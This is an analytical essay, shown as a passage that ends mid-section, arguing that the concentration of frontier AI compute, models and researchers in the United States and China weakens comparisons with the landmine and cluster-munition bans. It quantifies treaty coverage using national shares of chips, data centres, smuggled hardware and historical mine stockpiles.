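# Why the concentration of frontier AI in two states weakens comparisons with disarmament treaties

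## What are the treaty comparisons, and what do they assume?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of developing them. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some politicians have proposed international treaties to limit it. Neither government has accepted a binding limit, so some of the people proposing treaties want other states to go first.

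In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa banning anti-personnel landmines, without the United States, Russia or China. This precedent suggests that a similar number of states might be able to act on AI before the major powers do.

The middle powers would lead. These are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are not superpowers, such as Japan, South Korea, Canada, the United Kingdom, France and Germany. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, a Canadian news report of June 2026, quotes an unnamed policy adviser who told a meeting in Ottawa that "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada does not have the chips. The adviser took this as a reason to build a coalition. Whether a coalition would do better depends a good deal on how much frontier AI its members develop.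 The treaties that people cite as models differ widely in how much of the restricted activity their members carried out.

### The treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer anti-personnel mines. By August 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Ottawa Treaty*, 162 states had joined, but the United States, China, Russia, India and Pakistan had not.

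The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for weapons that scatter many bomblets over an area. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) counts 111 states in the convention, again without the United States, Russia and China.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 regulates who may have nuclear weapons. Five states that had tested them before 1967 may keep them for the time being, and all other members agree not to have them. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom were original members, and China and France joined in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, as Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

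The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons goes further and bans the weapons for every state that joins. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

The two climate agreements limit greenhouse gas emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for industrialised countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and China joined without a binding limit. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each member sets its own target. Both countries joined, though the United States has since given notice to leave twice.

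A treaty's membership matters because a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state that has not consented to it. This rule is Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work. States consent to most large treaties by ratifying or acceding to them, and a signature alone is not enough. A state that has consented is a state party, and any other is a non-party. The United States is a non-party to the Mine Ban Treaty, so it can produce landmines without breaking it. Similarly, if Canada, Japan and Germany agreed to ban large AI training runs, the American and Chinese governments would have no duty to stop a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. The one real exception is that a treaty rule can slowly become customary law, which also binds non-parties, but a state that objects from the beginning can usually avoid being bound.

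The consent rule also limits the main procedural attraction of the two weapons bans, which is that they avoided forums that decide by consensus. Both bans grew out of frustration with those forums. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) describes how a single dissenting state could hold up a mine ban in either the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons or the Conference on Disarmament, until Canada launched a separate process in October 1996. The cluster munitions talks also moved to a separate process in 2007. According to Wan and colleagues, these talks differed in that states committed to the goal before negotiating, worked to a two-year deadline, allowed votes, and let civil society groups take part. These procedures stop a great power from vetoing the text, but it can still decline to join the treaty and so not be bound by it.

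A powerful non-party can also weaken the parties' commitment to a treaty. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a "fundamental change of circumstances" can in narrow conditions justify leaving a treaty. Finke suggests that a likely case would be a non-party gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the parties have. But Article 62 covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and in a treaty without the United States and China, this situation would already exist at signature. States would therefore want a generous withdrawal clause or be reluctant to sign at all. Finke recommends a right to withdraw at four months' notice largely because some non-party might be able to develop frontier AI, and would leave the clause out if no such state existed.

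### Who uses these precedents for AI

Most AI treaty proposals regulate compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. In most of these proposals, large training runs are therefore the equivalent of making or laying mines.

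Research on how an AI treaty should operate has looked mainly at agreements that included the great powers. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five cases: the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arms, the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban, the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. It compares their purposes, powers, governance and responses to violations. Its lessons concern treaty design, such as the importance of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a member, until defectors revealed it. Because the United States and Russia belonged to all five arrangements, the cases are a poor guide to what happens when the main holders of a technology refuse to join.

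Finke's survey is wider and includes the 2017 nuclear ban and the Paris Agreement, but Finke's aim is to learn how treaties end. The survey assumes that the NATO states and China have signed and that only states with much less AI capability have not. The draft treaties make similar assumptions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. (Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks.) *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the chemical weapons ban, START and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, and reserves five of the fifteen seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council.

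Advocates who address the middle powers use much the same list, even though they want those countries to act first. In December 2025 Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, urged a committee of the Canadian House of Commons to have Canada begin negotiating a ban on superintelligence. His precedents were the nuclear treaty that Washington and Moscow signed in 1987 and the Montreal Protocol of the same year, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He said that in both cases the two superpowers agreed and the rest of the world followed. If so, the precedents are good support for a superpower agreement but weak support for Canada starting without them. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, uses nuclear weapons as a comparison in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026), and wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence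 at home and then gather a coalition. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also reasons from nuclear non-proliferation, but asks the United States to lead.

Writing about AI cites the landmine and cluster munition bans nearly always in connection with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch (2022) urged states to leave the stalled UN talks on such weapons and follow the alternative processes that produced earlier bans. Wan and colleagues recommend the cluster munitions route for the same purpose. Kamnerdrat takes the mine ban as the model but acknowledges that the autonomous weapons campaign has reproduced it poorly. Mines had visible victims, whereas the harm from autonomous weapons was still a forecast, and no permanent member of the Security Council has split from the others as France and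 Britain did over mines. The comparison still has some merit for autonomous weapons. Wan and colleagues point out that a state can develop one on civilian hardware, so a ban would have many potential makers among its members.

Few authors writing about frontier AI invoke the bans on mines or cluster munitions. *The Godfathers of AI, on the record*, an anonymous campaign page, explicitly invokes the mine ban, placing the Ottawa Treaty between the Montreal Protocol and an AI governance summit that it wants Canada to convene. The comparison is still worth testing because anyone who proposes an AI treaty without the two leading states needs a case in which states made progress without the great powers, and these two bans are the best-known candidates.

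### The argument to test

The case against the comparison runs as follows.

1. The earlier bans worked because the states willing to join carried on much of the banned activity themselves.
2. Two states, the United States and China, carry on almost all frontier AI.
3. So a treaty without those two states would restrain little frontier AI.

One explanation for the success of the earlier bans is that their members had something to give up. This fits the description of the mine ban treaty by Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against mines. She called it the first comprehensive prohibition of a conventional weapon "in widespread use" (Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*). A serious rival explanation is that the bans worked by stigma, which also affects states that don't join. The International Committee of the Red Cross made roughly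 this case during the mine ban negotiations, according to its history *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. It argued that no major treaty of humanitarian law had won universal support at the outset. Several states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against poison gas, and two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, yet the great majority of states observed the rules. Wan and colleagues also argue that the cluster munitions ban has damaged users' reputations, though they record that Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons openly.

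If stigma produced most of the restraint, the share of the activity covered by the treaty matters less than the argument implies. But it is unclear how far the Red Cross's examples apply to AI. An army can give up expanding bullets and lose very little, while both leading AI states regard frontier AI as a source of military and economic strength. A government's willingness to give up something of little value is weak evidence that it would accept limits that might weaken it considerably.

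How concentrated frontier AI is in two states depends on whether one counts chips, models, laboratories or researchers. Focusing on those two also leaves out states that do little frontier AI work but may control technology it requires. Miotti notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and that ASML, a Dutch company, is the only builder of the lithography machines needed to make them.

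The conclusion follows only if a treaty restrains its parties and nobody else. The consent rule makes this true of legal duties, but a treaty can also influence how outsiders behave. Miotti would have members respond to any outsider's attempt at superintelligence with export controls and sanctions. The *Tentative Draft* sets a presumption against selling AI chips to non-parties and allows military action as a last resort. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who heads the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada, took a different approach in testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in January 2026. He proposed that Canada lay the groundwork for a treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis leaves them no alternative. Under that plan, it hardly matters how much frontier AI development the first members do, because the text is meant for later use.

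The argument may overstate how much a partial AI treaty would achieve. Under a mine ban, each field left unmined spares the people who cross it, whatever other armies do, so the benefits add up. Advocates of a superintelligence ban describe a danger that one non-party could create alone. The *Tentative Draft* treats a single superintelligence built by any non-party as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that is right, a treaty covering half of frontier AI would provide far less than half the protection, and one covering a tenth might provide almost none. A treaty with milder aims, such as safety testing or limits on what companies may sell within the members' borders, would face this problem less.

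### Two measures

Comparing mines with computing power requires a common measure. Two simple measures work better than counting treaty signatures, because a signature count gives a state with no mines the same weight as a state with millions.

A treaty's coverage is its parties' combined share of the worldwide activity that the treaty regulates.

The effective number of holders describes how widely the activity is spread, whoever has joined. Square each state's share, add the squares, and divide one by the result:

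N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the national shares, written as fractions. Economists call the sum of their squares the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and use it to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Squaring gives larger shares more weight. N equals the number of states when all hold equal shares, and falls towards 1 as one state comes to hold nearly everything.

Suppose four states each account for 25 per cent of an activity. The squares of their shares add up to 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25, and N is 4. If three of the four sign a treaty, coverage is 75 per cent. Now suppose one state accounts for 85 per cent and the other three for 5 per cent each. The squares add up to 0.7225 + 0.0075 = 0.73, and N is about 1.4. If the three smaller states sign, the treaty again has three of the four states, but coverage is only 15 per cent.

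N takes no account of which states are willing to sign a treaty, so two states with half each give an N of 2 whether both would sign or neither would. Coverage depends entirely on who signs. Without the United States and China, it cannot exceed 100 per cent minus their combined share, even if every other state joins.

Both also depend on which activity one counts. For mines, this could be stockpiling, production, export or use, and a state that exported none might still hold millions. For AI, an American-owned chip in a Norwegian data centre counts towards Norway by location and towards the United States by ownership.

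## How concentrated is frontier AI in the United States and China?

The United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute, about 90 per cent of its notable new models and roughly 70 per cent of its leading researchers. These figures come from different years, but all of them support the claim that the two states do most frontier AI work, though the share of researchers is well below "almost all".

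The balance between the two states varies even more depending on the measure. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China but less than twice as many notable models. More of the leading researchers earned their first degree in China than in any other country.

### Where the chips are

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development, produces most of the public estimates of national compute. In October 2026 its staff used customs records to work out where AI chips had gone. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries combined.

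The method is possible because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). Customs records show where the chips went next. The records exclude chips that China makes for itself, so Epoch adds an estimate of those.

Customs records can also place a chip in the wrong country if someone later smuggles it to another. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap. A count based only on Malaysian import records would place those servers in Malaysia.

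Epoch AI usually reports compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that many AI companies have used for training. To convert another chip, Epoch divides that chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak rates come from specifications, and a chip with poor software or slow connections may do much less useful work than its peak rate suggests.

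According to 何, China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the compute. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. American export controls have kept the best chips out of legal trade with China, and Chinese companies depend more on weaker ones.

The American share has been rising, and in the first half of 2026 the United States took 78 per cent of new compute. Recent deliveries strongly affect national shares because the world's stock is growing so fast. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three in*, reported that just over 60 very large data centres, three of them in China, were running or under construction in July 2026. Liang put their combined capacity at about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute, which implies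 a world total of about 44 million. Epoch's figures for the end of 2025 imply only about 20 million. The comparison is rough because some of the sites were unfinished, but any national share that is a year old describes a much smaller stock.

The customs shares give an effective number of holders, N, of just under 2. The squares of the American and Chinese shares are 0.5184 and 0.0100. If one state held all of the remaining 18 per cent, the square of its share would add 0.0324, and N would be 1 / 0.5608, or about 1.8. If many states each held a tiny share, their squares would add almost nothing, and N would be 1 / 0.5284, or about 1.9. AI compute is therefore slightly more concentrated than if two states each owned half, even though other countries have nearly a fifth.

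### The "90 per cent" figure

People often say that the United States and China together hold 90 per cent of compute. The figure comes from an older Epoch AI dataset of GPU clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that work together. In that dataset, the United States had about three-quarters of the clusters' total performance in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent.

Researchers compiled the cluster dataset from public information about individual machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total. A small cluster in Denmark or Chile is less likely to attract a news report than a giant one in Texas, so the dataset probably misses more of the compute outside the two leaders. Its coverage of China is also poor. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the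 figures include only verified systems and China discloses little about the rest.

The customs estimate is meant to cover all chips, so it is a better basis for national shares. It lowers the combined share of the United States and China from 90 to 82 per cent and nearly doubles the share of all other states, from 10 to 18 per cent. Most of those states are still minor holders. Epoch's account of the cluster data describes the roles of Germany, Japan and France as marginal, although all three were leaders in traditional scientific supercomputing.

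Data-centre power capacity is spread more evenly than AI compute. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that American data centres will have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones over 24. It puts the rest of Asia and the Pacific at about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together at about 14, and Latin America at about 2. That would give the United States half of the total and China 22 per cent. These figures include data centres that do ordinary computing, so they are a poor measure of frontier AI. However, China has over 40 per cent as much data-centre power as the United States but only about 14 per cent as much AI compute, which suggests that it is short of chips more than of buildings and electricity. The paper also reports that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

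### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's capacity is in chips it designed itself.

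The full American share is larger, because other American companies also own chips. They include CoreWeave, which rents out compute, and xAI, an AI developer that SpaceX has since bought. xAI had roughly 3 per cent of the world total, so American companies owned at least 74 per cent. Epoch based these estimates on chip makers' revenue, analysts' research and reports of large purchases. The exact American share is unknown because Epoch assigned a significant minority of chips to "other" owners.

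American companies commonly build data centres abroad, so they own some of the 18 per cent of compute outside the United States and China. Subtracting one estimate from the other would not show how much, because the two cover different periods and use different data. Some future projects will be hard to assign to one country. Epoch's cluster list includes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that G42, an Emirati company, would build and then operate with several American companies. A host government can regulate such a site under its own law, but the American owners decide where their next chips go.

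The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American laboratories, rent nearly all of their compute. OpenAI gets most of it from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta use many of their own chips to choose advertisements, recommend content and add AI features to existing products. A country's stock of AI chips therefore includes much capacity that is not used to develop frontier models.

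Training compute is closer to what most proposed AI treaties would limit. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up estimates of training compute for the models in an Epoch database, dividing international projects among the countries involved. As of August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total. The database covers only selected models, so a large secret training run elsewhere would not appear. But a run of that size needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and no state other than these two has shown signs of hiding one.

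### Smuggling and China's share

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The estimate excludes capacity that they can legally rent in other countries, subject to some restrictions. It also excludes the large numbers of chips that smugglers have brought into China since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

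Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 per cent of the world's compute and about a third of China's.

Epoch's researchers estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. They first used indictments and press investigations, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. They lowered this figure because some allegations may be false and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that the authorities and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the total. This gave a median of about 530,000. They then looked at the market inside China, where selling smuggled chips is legal, and multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, which gave about 700,000.

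Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the reported diversions. In the larger one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed servers on to China. The indictment explicitly places only about $510 million of this hardware in China. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose Malaysian data centres appear to contain tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. If none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China, the documented total would fall by more than a third.

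Other estimates are similar in scale but rely on some of the same evidence. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, starting from a 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security. Epoch also used the Center's method for its market estimate. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. This appears to be Epoch's count of 466,000 chips, which comes to 660,000 H100-equivalents because many of the chips are more powerful than an H100.

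In December 2026, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave a higher estimate, saying that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly 1.4 with cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.1 million H100s. Newer chips would provide more compute for the same power. The figure is therefore in the upper part of Epoch's range or above it, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026.

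Adding Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute to the legal stock raises China's share of the world's compute at the end of 2025 to between 8 and 9 per cent. The low and high ends of Epoch's range give about 7 and 13 per cent. Smuggling therefore adds a lot to China's compute but changes the world distribution rather little. Even with the highest figure, all Chinese companies together would have had little more than half as much compute as Google.

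The Chinese government has also held back some imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so the stockpile has nearly as much computing power as Epoch's median estimate for all chips smuggled by the end of 2025. China's share could jump if the government let the stockpile in.

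### The largest sites

Large training runs need many chips in one place or closely connected, so the biggest sites are a better guide to the frontier than national totals. The biggest is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) report in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 14 times the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

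Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, judged from the units' size how much heat they could remove, and used that to estimate how much power the servers could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They left out one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for AI servers. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, arriving at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

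A 910C has about three-quarters of the capacity of an H100, so Horinger has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 1.1 million, which is about eight times as many as the top of Horinger's range. Cottier and Bye searched for bigger Chinese sites and found two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. A bigger secret site is possible, but Horinger alone had used 11 per cent of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold, so there cannot be many sites of its size running on that chip. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the part now running at $6.4 billion.

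### Models and laboratories

The usual source for the number of AI models by country is the AI Index, an annual statistical report from Stanford University. The 2026 edition counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and one each from a few other countries. The United States and China therefore account for about 90 per cent of the total, which matches the old compute figure only by coincidence.

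The counts come from Epoch's database of notable models. Epoch's staff include a model if it improved on the best result in a recognised test, gathered more than a thousand citations, had historical importance or came into wide use. Some of these conditions require judgement. The Index credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors worked at an institution there. A model by a joint team from Beijing and Toronto would count once for China and once for Canada, so the national counts can add up to more than the number of models.

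A count of notable models also gives each one the same weight, whether it cost a few million dollars to train or a billion. South Korea's five models show that it has capable developers, but not that it accounts for 5 or 6 per cent of frontier AI. The count overstates China's share for the same reason. China had 60 per cent as many notable models as the United States in 2025, with about one-seventh of the compute.

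American models are also better on average. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's best models several months or more behind on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks. AEI's *AI competition with China continues to heat up* quotes Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, who puts the gap at about seven months. Everlyn and colleagues instead place China at the frontier, citing the language models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, and Seedance, which they regard as the best video generator in the world. These assessments differ partly because they disagree about which models to count. China is stronger in video and in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to run and modify, than in the most capable general-purpose systems.

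The leading laboratories are in the same two countries. The main American ones in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The main Chinese ones include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are the best-known developers elsewhere, but Epoch describes the United States and China as far ahead of all other countries.

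Google DeepMind is harder to assign to one country. It has its headquarters and many of its researchers in London, so the United Kingdom has a better claim to host a frontier laboratory than any other middle power. But its parent company is American, and it presumably does most of its work on Google's chips. The British government could regulate the staff in London, but it could not easily stop Google from continuing the same project in California.

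### Researchers

Researchers are more widely spread than anything else frontier AI requires. MacroPolo, then a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of these researchers, 42 per cent worked in the United States, 28 per cent in China and 30 per cent in other countries. Three years earlier, 59 per cent had worked in the United States and 11 per cent in China.

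The order reverses if one counts researchers by origin. Using the country of first degree as a proxy, MacroPolo found that 47 per cent came from China and 18 per cent from the United States. American AI research therefore relies heavily on people who grew up in China. The top 2 per cent of researchers were less evenly spread, with 57 per cent working in the United States and only 12 per cent in China.

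These data predate most of the recent boom, and conference papers are an imperfect guide to work at companies that now publish little. Two studies from 2025 give some idea of what has happened since. Zegart and Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work, so China can evidently train frontier researchers without American universities. Sheehan and Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still were.

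However, the 2026 AI Index reports that the inflow of AI researchers and developers to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. This figure measures yearly arrivals, so the number already in the country may not have fallen. If most earlier arrivals stay, as the Carnegie study suggests, the American share will decline slowly as new graduates build careers elsewhere.

The share of researchers outside the United States and China, 30 per cent, overstates the middle powers' share of frontier AI. A group in Montreal or Zurich can publish an important method, but turning it into a frontier model takes a very large amount of compute. Many of these researchers also work for American companies or rent American chips.

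### How unequal the two leaders are

Calculating N for each measure shows how much the choice matters.

| What is counted | Date | United States | China | Other states | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of selected models (Poleg) | August 2026 | Nearly all, with China | Nearly all, with the United States | Very little | Unknown |
| Compute by nationality of owner (Epoch AI) | End of 2025 | At least 74% | 8–9%, with smuggled chips | At most 18% | At most 1.8 |
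| Compute by location (Epoch AI) | Delivered since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 18% | 1.8–1.9 |
| Notable models (AI Index) | 2025 | 50 models | 30 models | Fewer than 12 models | About 2.3 |
| Power of all data centres (Everlyn and colleagues) | End of 2026 | 50% | 22% | 28% | 3.0–3.3 |
| Leading researchers by workplace (MacroPolo) | 2022 | 42% | 28% | 30% | 2.9–3.9 |

The United States and China together have a larger share of notable models than of compute by location, but N is higher for models because they are split more evenly between the two countries. For compute, N is below 2 almost entirely because of the United States, whose share alone accounts for more than 90 per cent of the sum of squared shares.

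Chinese companies also trail American ones in AI spending, revenue and chip production. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Somala and Bye (2026) calculate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer.

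China matters more than its share of compute suggests, because a laboratory seven months behind the leader can build today's best models within a year. No other country is in that position. But a treaty would lose far more coverage without the United States than without China. It could cover up to 90 per cent of the world's AI compute by location if only China stayed out, but at most 28 per cent if only the United States did.

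## How widely spread were landmines and cluster munitions?

More than 50 states have made landmines, and about seven in ten of them joined the 1997 ban, but a few states that stayed out had the largest stockpiles. Cluster munitions are closer to frontier AI, because the states that joined the 2008 ban had at most a fifth of the known stock, about the same as the share of AI compute outside the United States and China. Both bans still did some good, mainly because these weapons injure people near where armies use them.

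### Landmine producers

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) lists 36 parties to the Mine Ban Treaty that once made antipersonnel mines, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom, and smaller producers such as Albania, Peru and Uganda. It still lists twelve non-parties as producers: Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Iran, Myanmar, the two Koreas, Vietnam, Singapore, Cuba and Armenia. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States also stayed out of the treaty but had stopped making mines.

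The campaign counts 51 past and present producers, and the treaty covered 36 of them, or 71 per cent. Finland and Poland, which both made mines in the past, have since left the treaty, reducing its coverage to 34 of 51, or 67 per cent. However, the campaign's lists add up to 52 states, which would make the two figures 69 and 65 per cent.

Counting the producers that joined overstates the treaty's effect. The count gives Uganda the same weight as Russia, and it may include states that had already stopped making mines by 1997, for which joining changed little. A state could also stop without any treaty. Egypt says it stopped producing and exporting mines in the 1980s, in a statement reproduced by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025).

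Most of the 12 remaining producers also seem to be inactive. In 2025, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be making or developing mines. The previous year's summary, ICBL-CMC's *Major Findings*, also named Iran and Pakistan. The others stay on the list because they have not promised to give up production permanently. Singapore is still listed even though its only known manufacturer said in 2015 that it had left the business.

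Mine production is even more widely spread than the number of producer states suggests, because people also make mines in workshops. Armed groups in Colombia, Gaza, Myanmar and Yemen have made their own in recent years. Ukraine, a party to the treaty, told the other parties in April 2025 that nobody produces antipersonnel mines on its territory. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines found Ukrainian volunteers raising money on social media for 10,000 mines, which they planned to make with 3D printers and drop from drones.

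### Landmine stockpiles

The treaty's coverage was lower when measured by stockpile. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines reports that 94 parties have finished destroying their stocks, which totalled more than 55 million mines. Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines and still have 3.6 million between them, so the parties began with roughly 59 million. The campaign estimated in 1999 that non-parties had about 160 million, which would put the parties' share of the world's stockpile at 27 per cent.

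The 1999 estimate may be far too high. The campaign used to put China's stockpile at 110 million mines, until China said in 2014 that it had fewer than 5 million. It is unclear how China reached that number. China may have counted each container that scatters many mines as a single mine. But if China had only 5 million mines in 1999, all non-parties together had about 55 million, and the treaty's coverage was 52 per cent rather than about a quarter. Both coverage figures are slightly too low, because Greece and Ukraine joined after 1999 and this method counts their mines under both parties and non-parties.

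The same revision explains most of the apparent fall in non-parties' stocks, from 160 million mines in 1999 to under 50 million now. Non-parties, including China, Russia and the United States, do occasionally destroy old mines. But up to 105 million of the 110 million mines no longer counted may never have existed, so the fall is weak evidence that the treaty changed these states' behaviour.

Russia has about 26.5 million of the remaining mines, Pakistan an estimated 6 million, India 4 to 5 million, China fewer than 5 million and the United States 3 million. With the Greek and Ukrainian stocks included, the effective number of holders, N, is between 2.9 and 3.6, depending on how many mines other states have. For AI compute by location, N is below 2. Mines are now fairly concentrated too, with about half in Russia, partly because the treaty's members destroyed theirs. Members now hold only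 about 7 per cent of the remaining stock, which greatly understates the share the treaty covered at the start.

### Where armies laid mines

Nobody counts how many mines each army lays. A list of countries with mined land gives a rough idea of past use, although a foreign army or rebels may have laid the mines. In 2025 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines counted at least 57 mined countries and areas, of which 32, or 56 per cent, were parties to the treaty with a duty to clear their land. That share was probably higher when the treaty began, because countries leave the list once they finish clearing.

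Most of the governments that lay mines today are outside the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), a report on the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, names Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as recent users, of which only Ukraine is a party to the treaty. A working ban would produce this pattern, since members would stop laying mines and only outsiders would continue.

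The same report lists 12 countries where armed groups recently laid mines, ten of which are parties to the treaty. A government's signature does little to restrain the rebels it is fighting, though at least 70 such groups have themselves promised not to use mines since 1997. In 2024, improvised mines caused more casualties than any other type.

Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Just over half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have not joined the treaty. In Syria, many of the victims were returning home after the war.

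### Cluster munitions

The ban on cluster munitions began with less support from producers. By 2025, 18 states had stopped making these weapons, and all except Argentina were parties to the ban. Mines Action Canada (2026), announcing the results of Cluster Munition Monitor 2026, lists 18 states that still make them or reserve the right to, none of which is a party. If no state is on both lists, 17 of the 36 past and present producers (47 per cent) have joined the ban.

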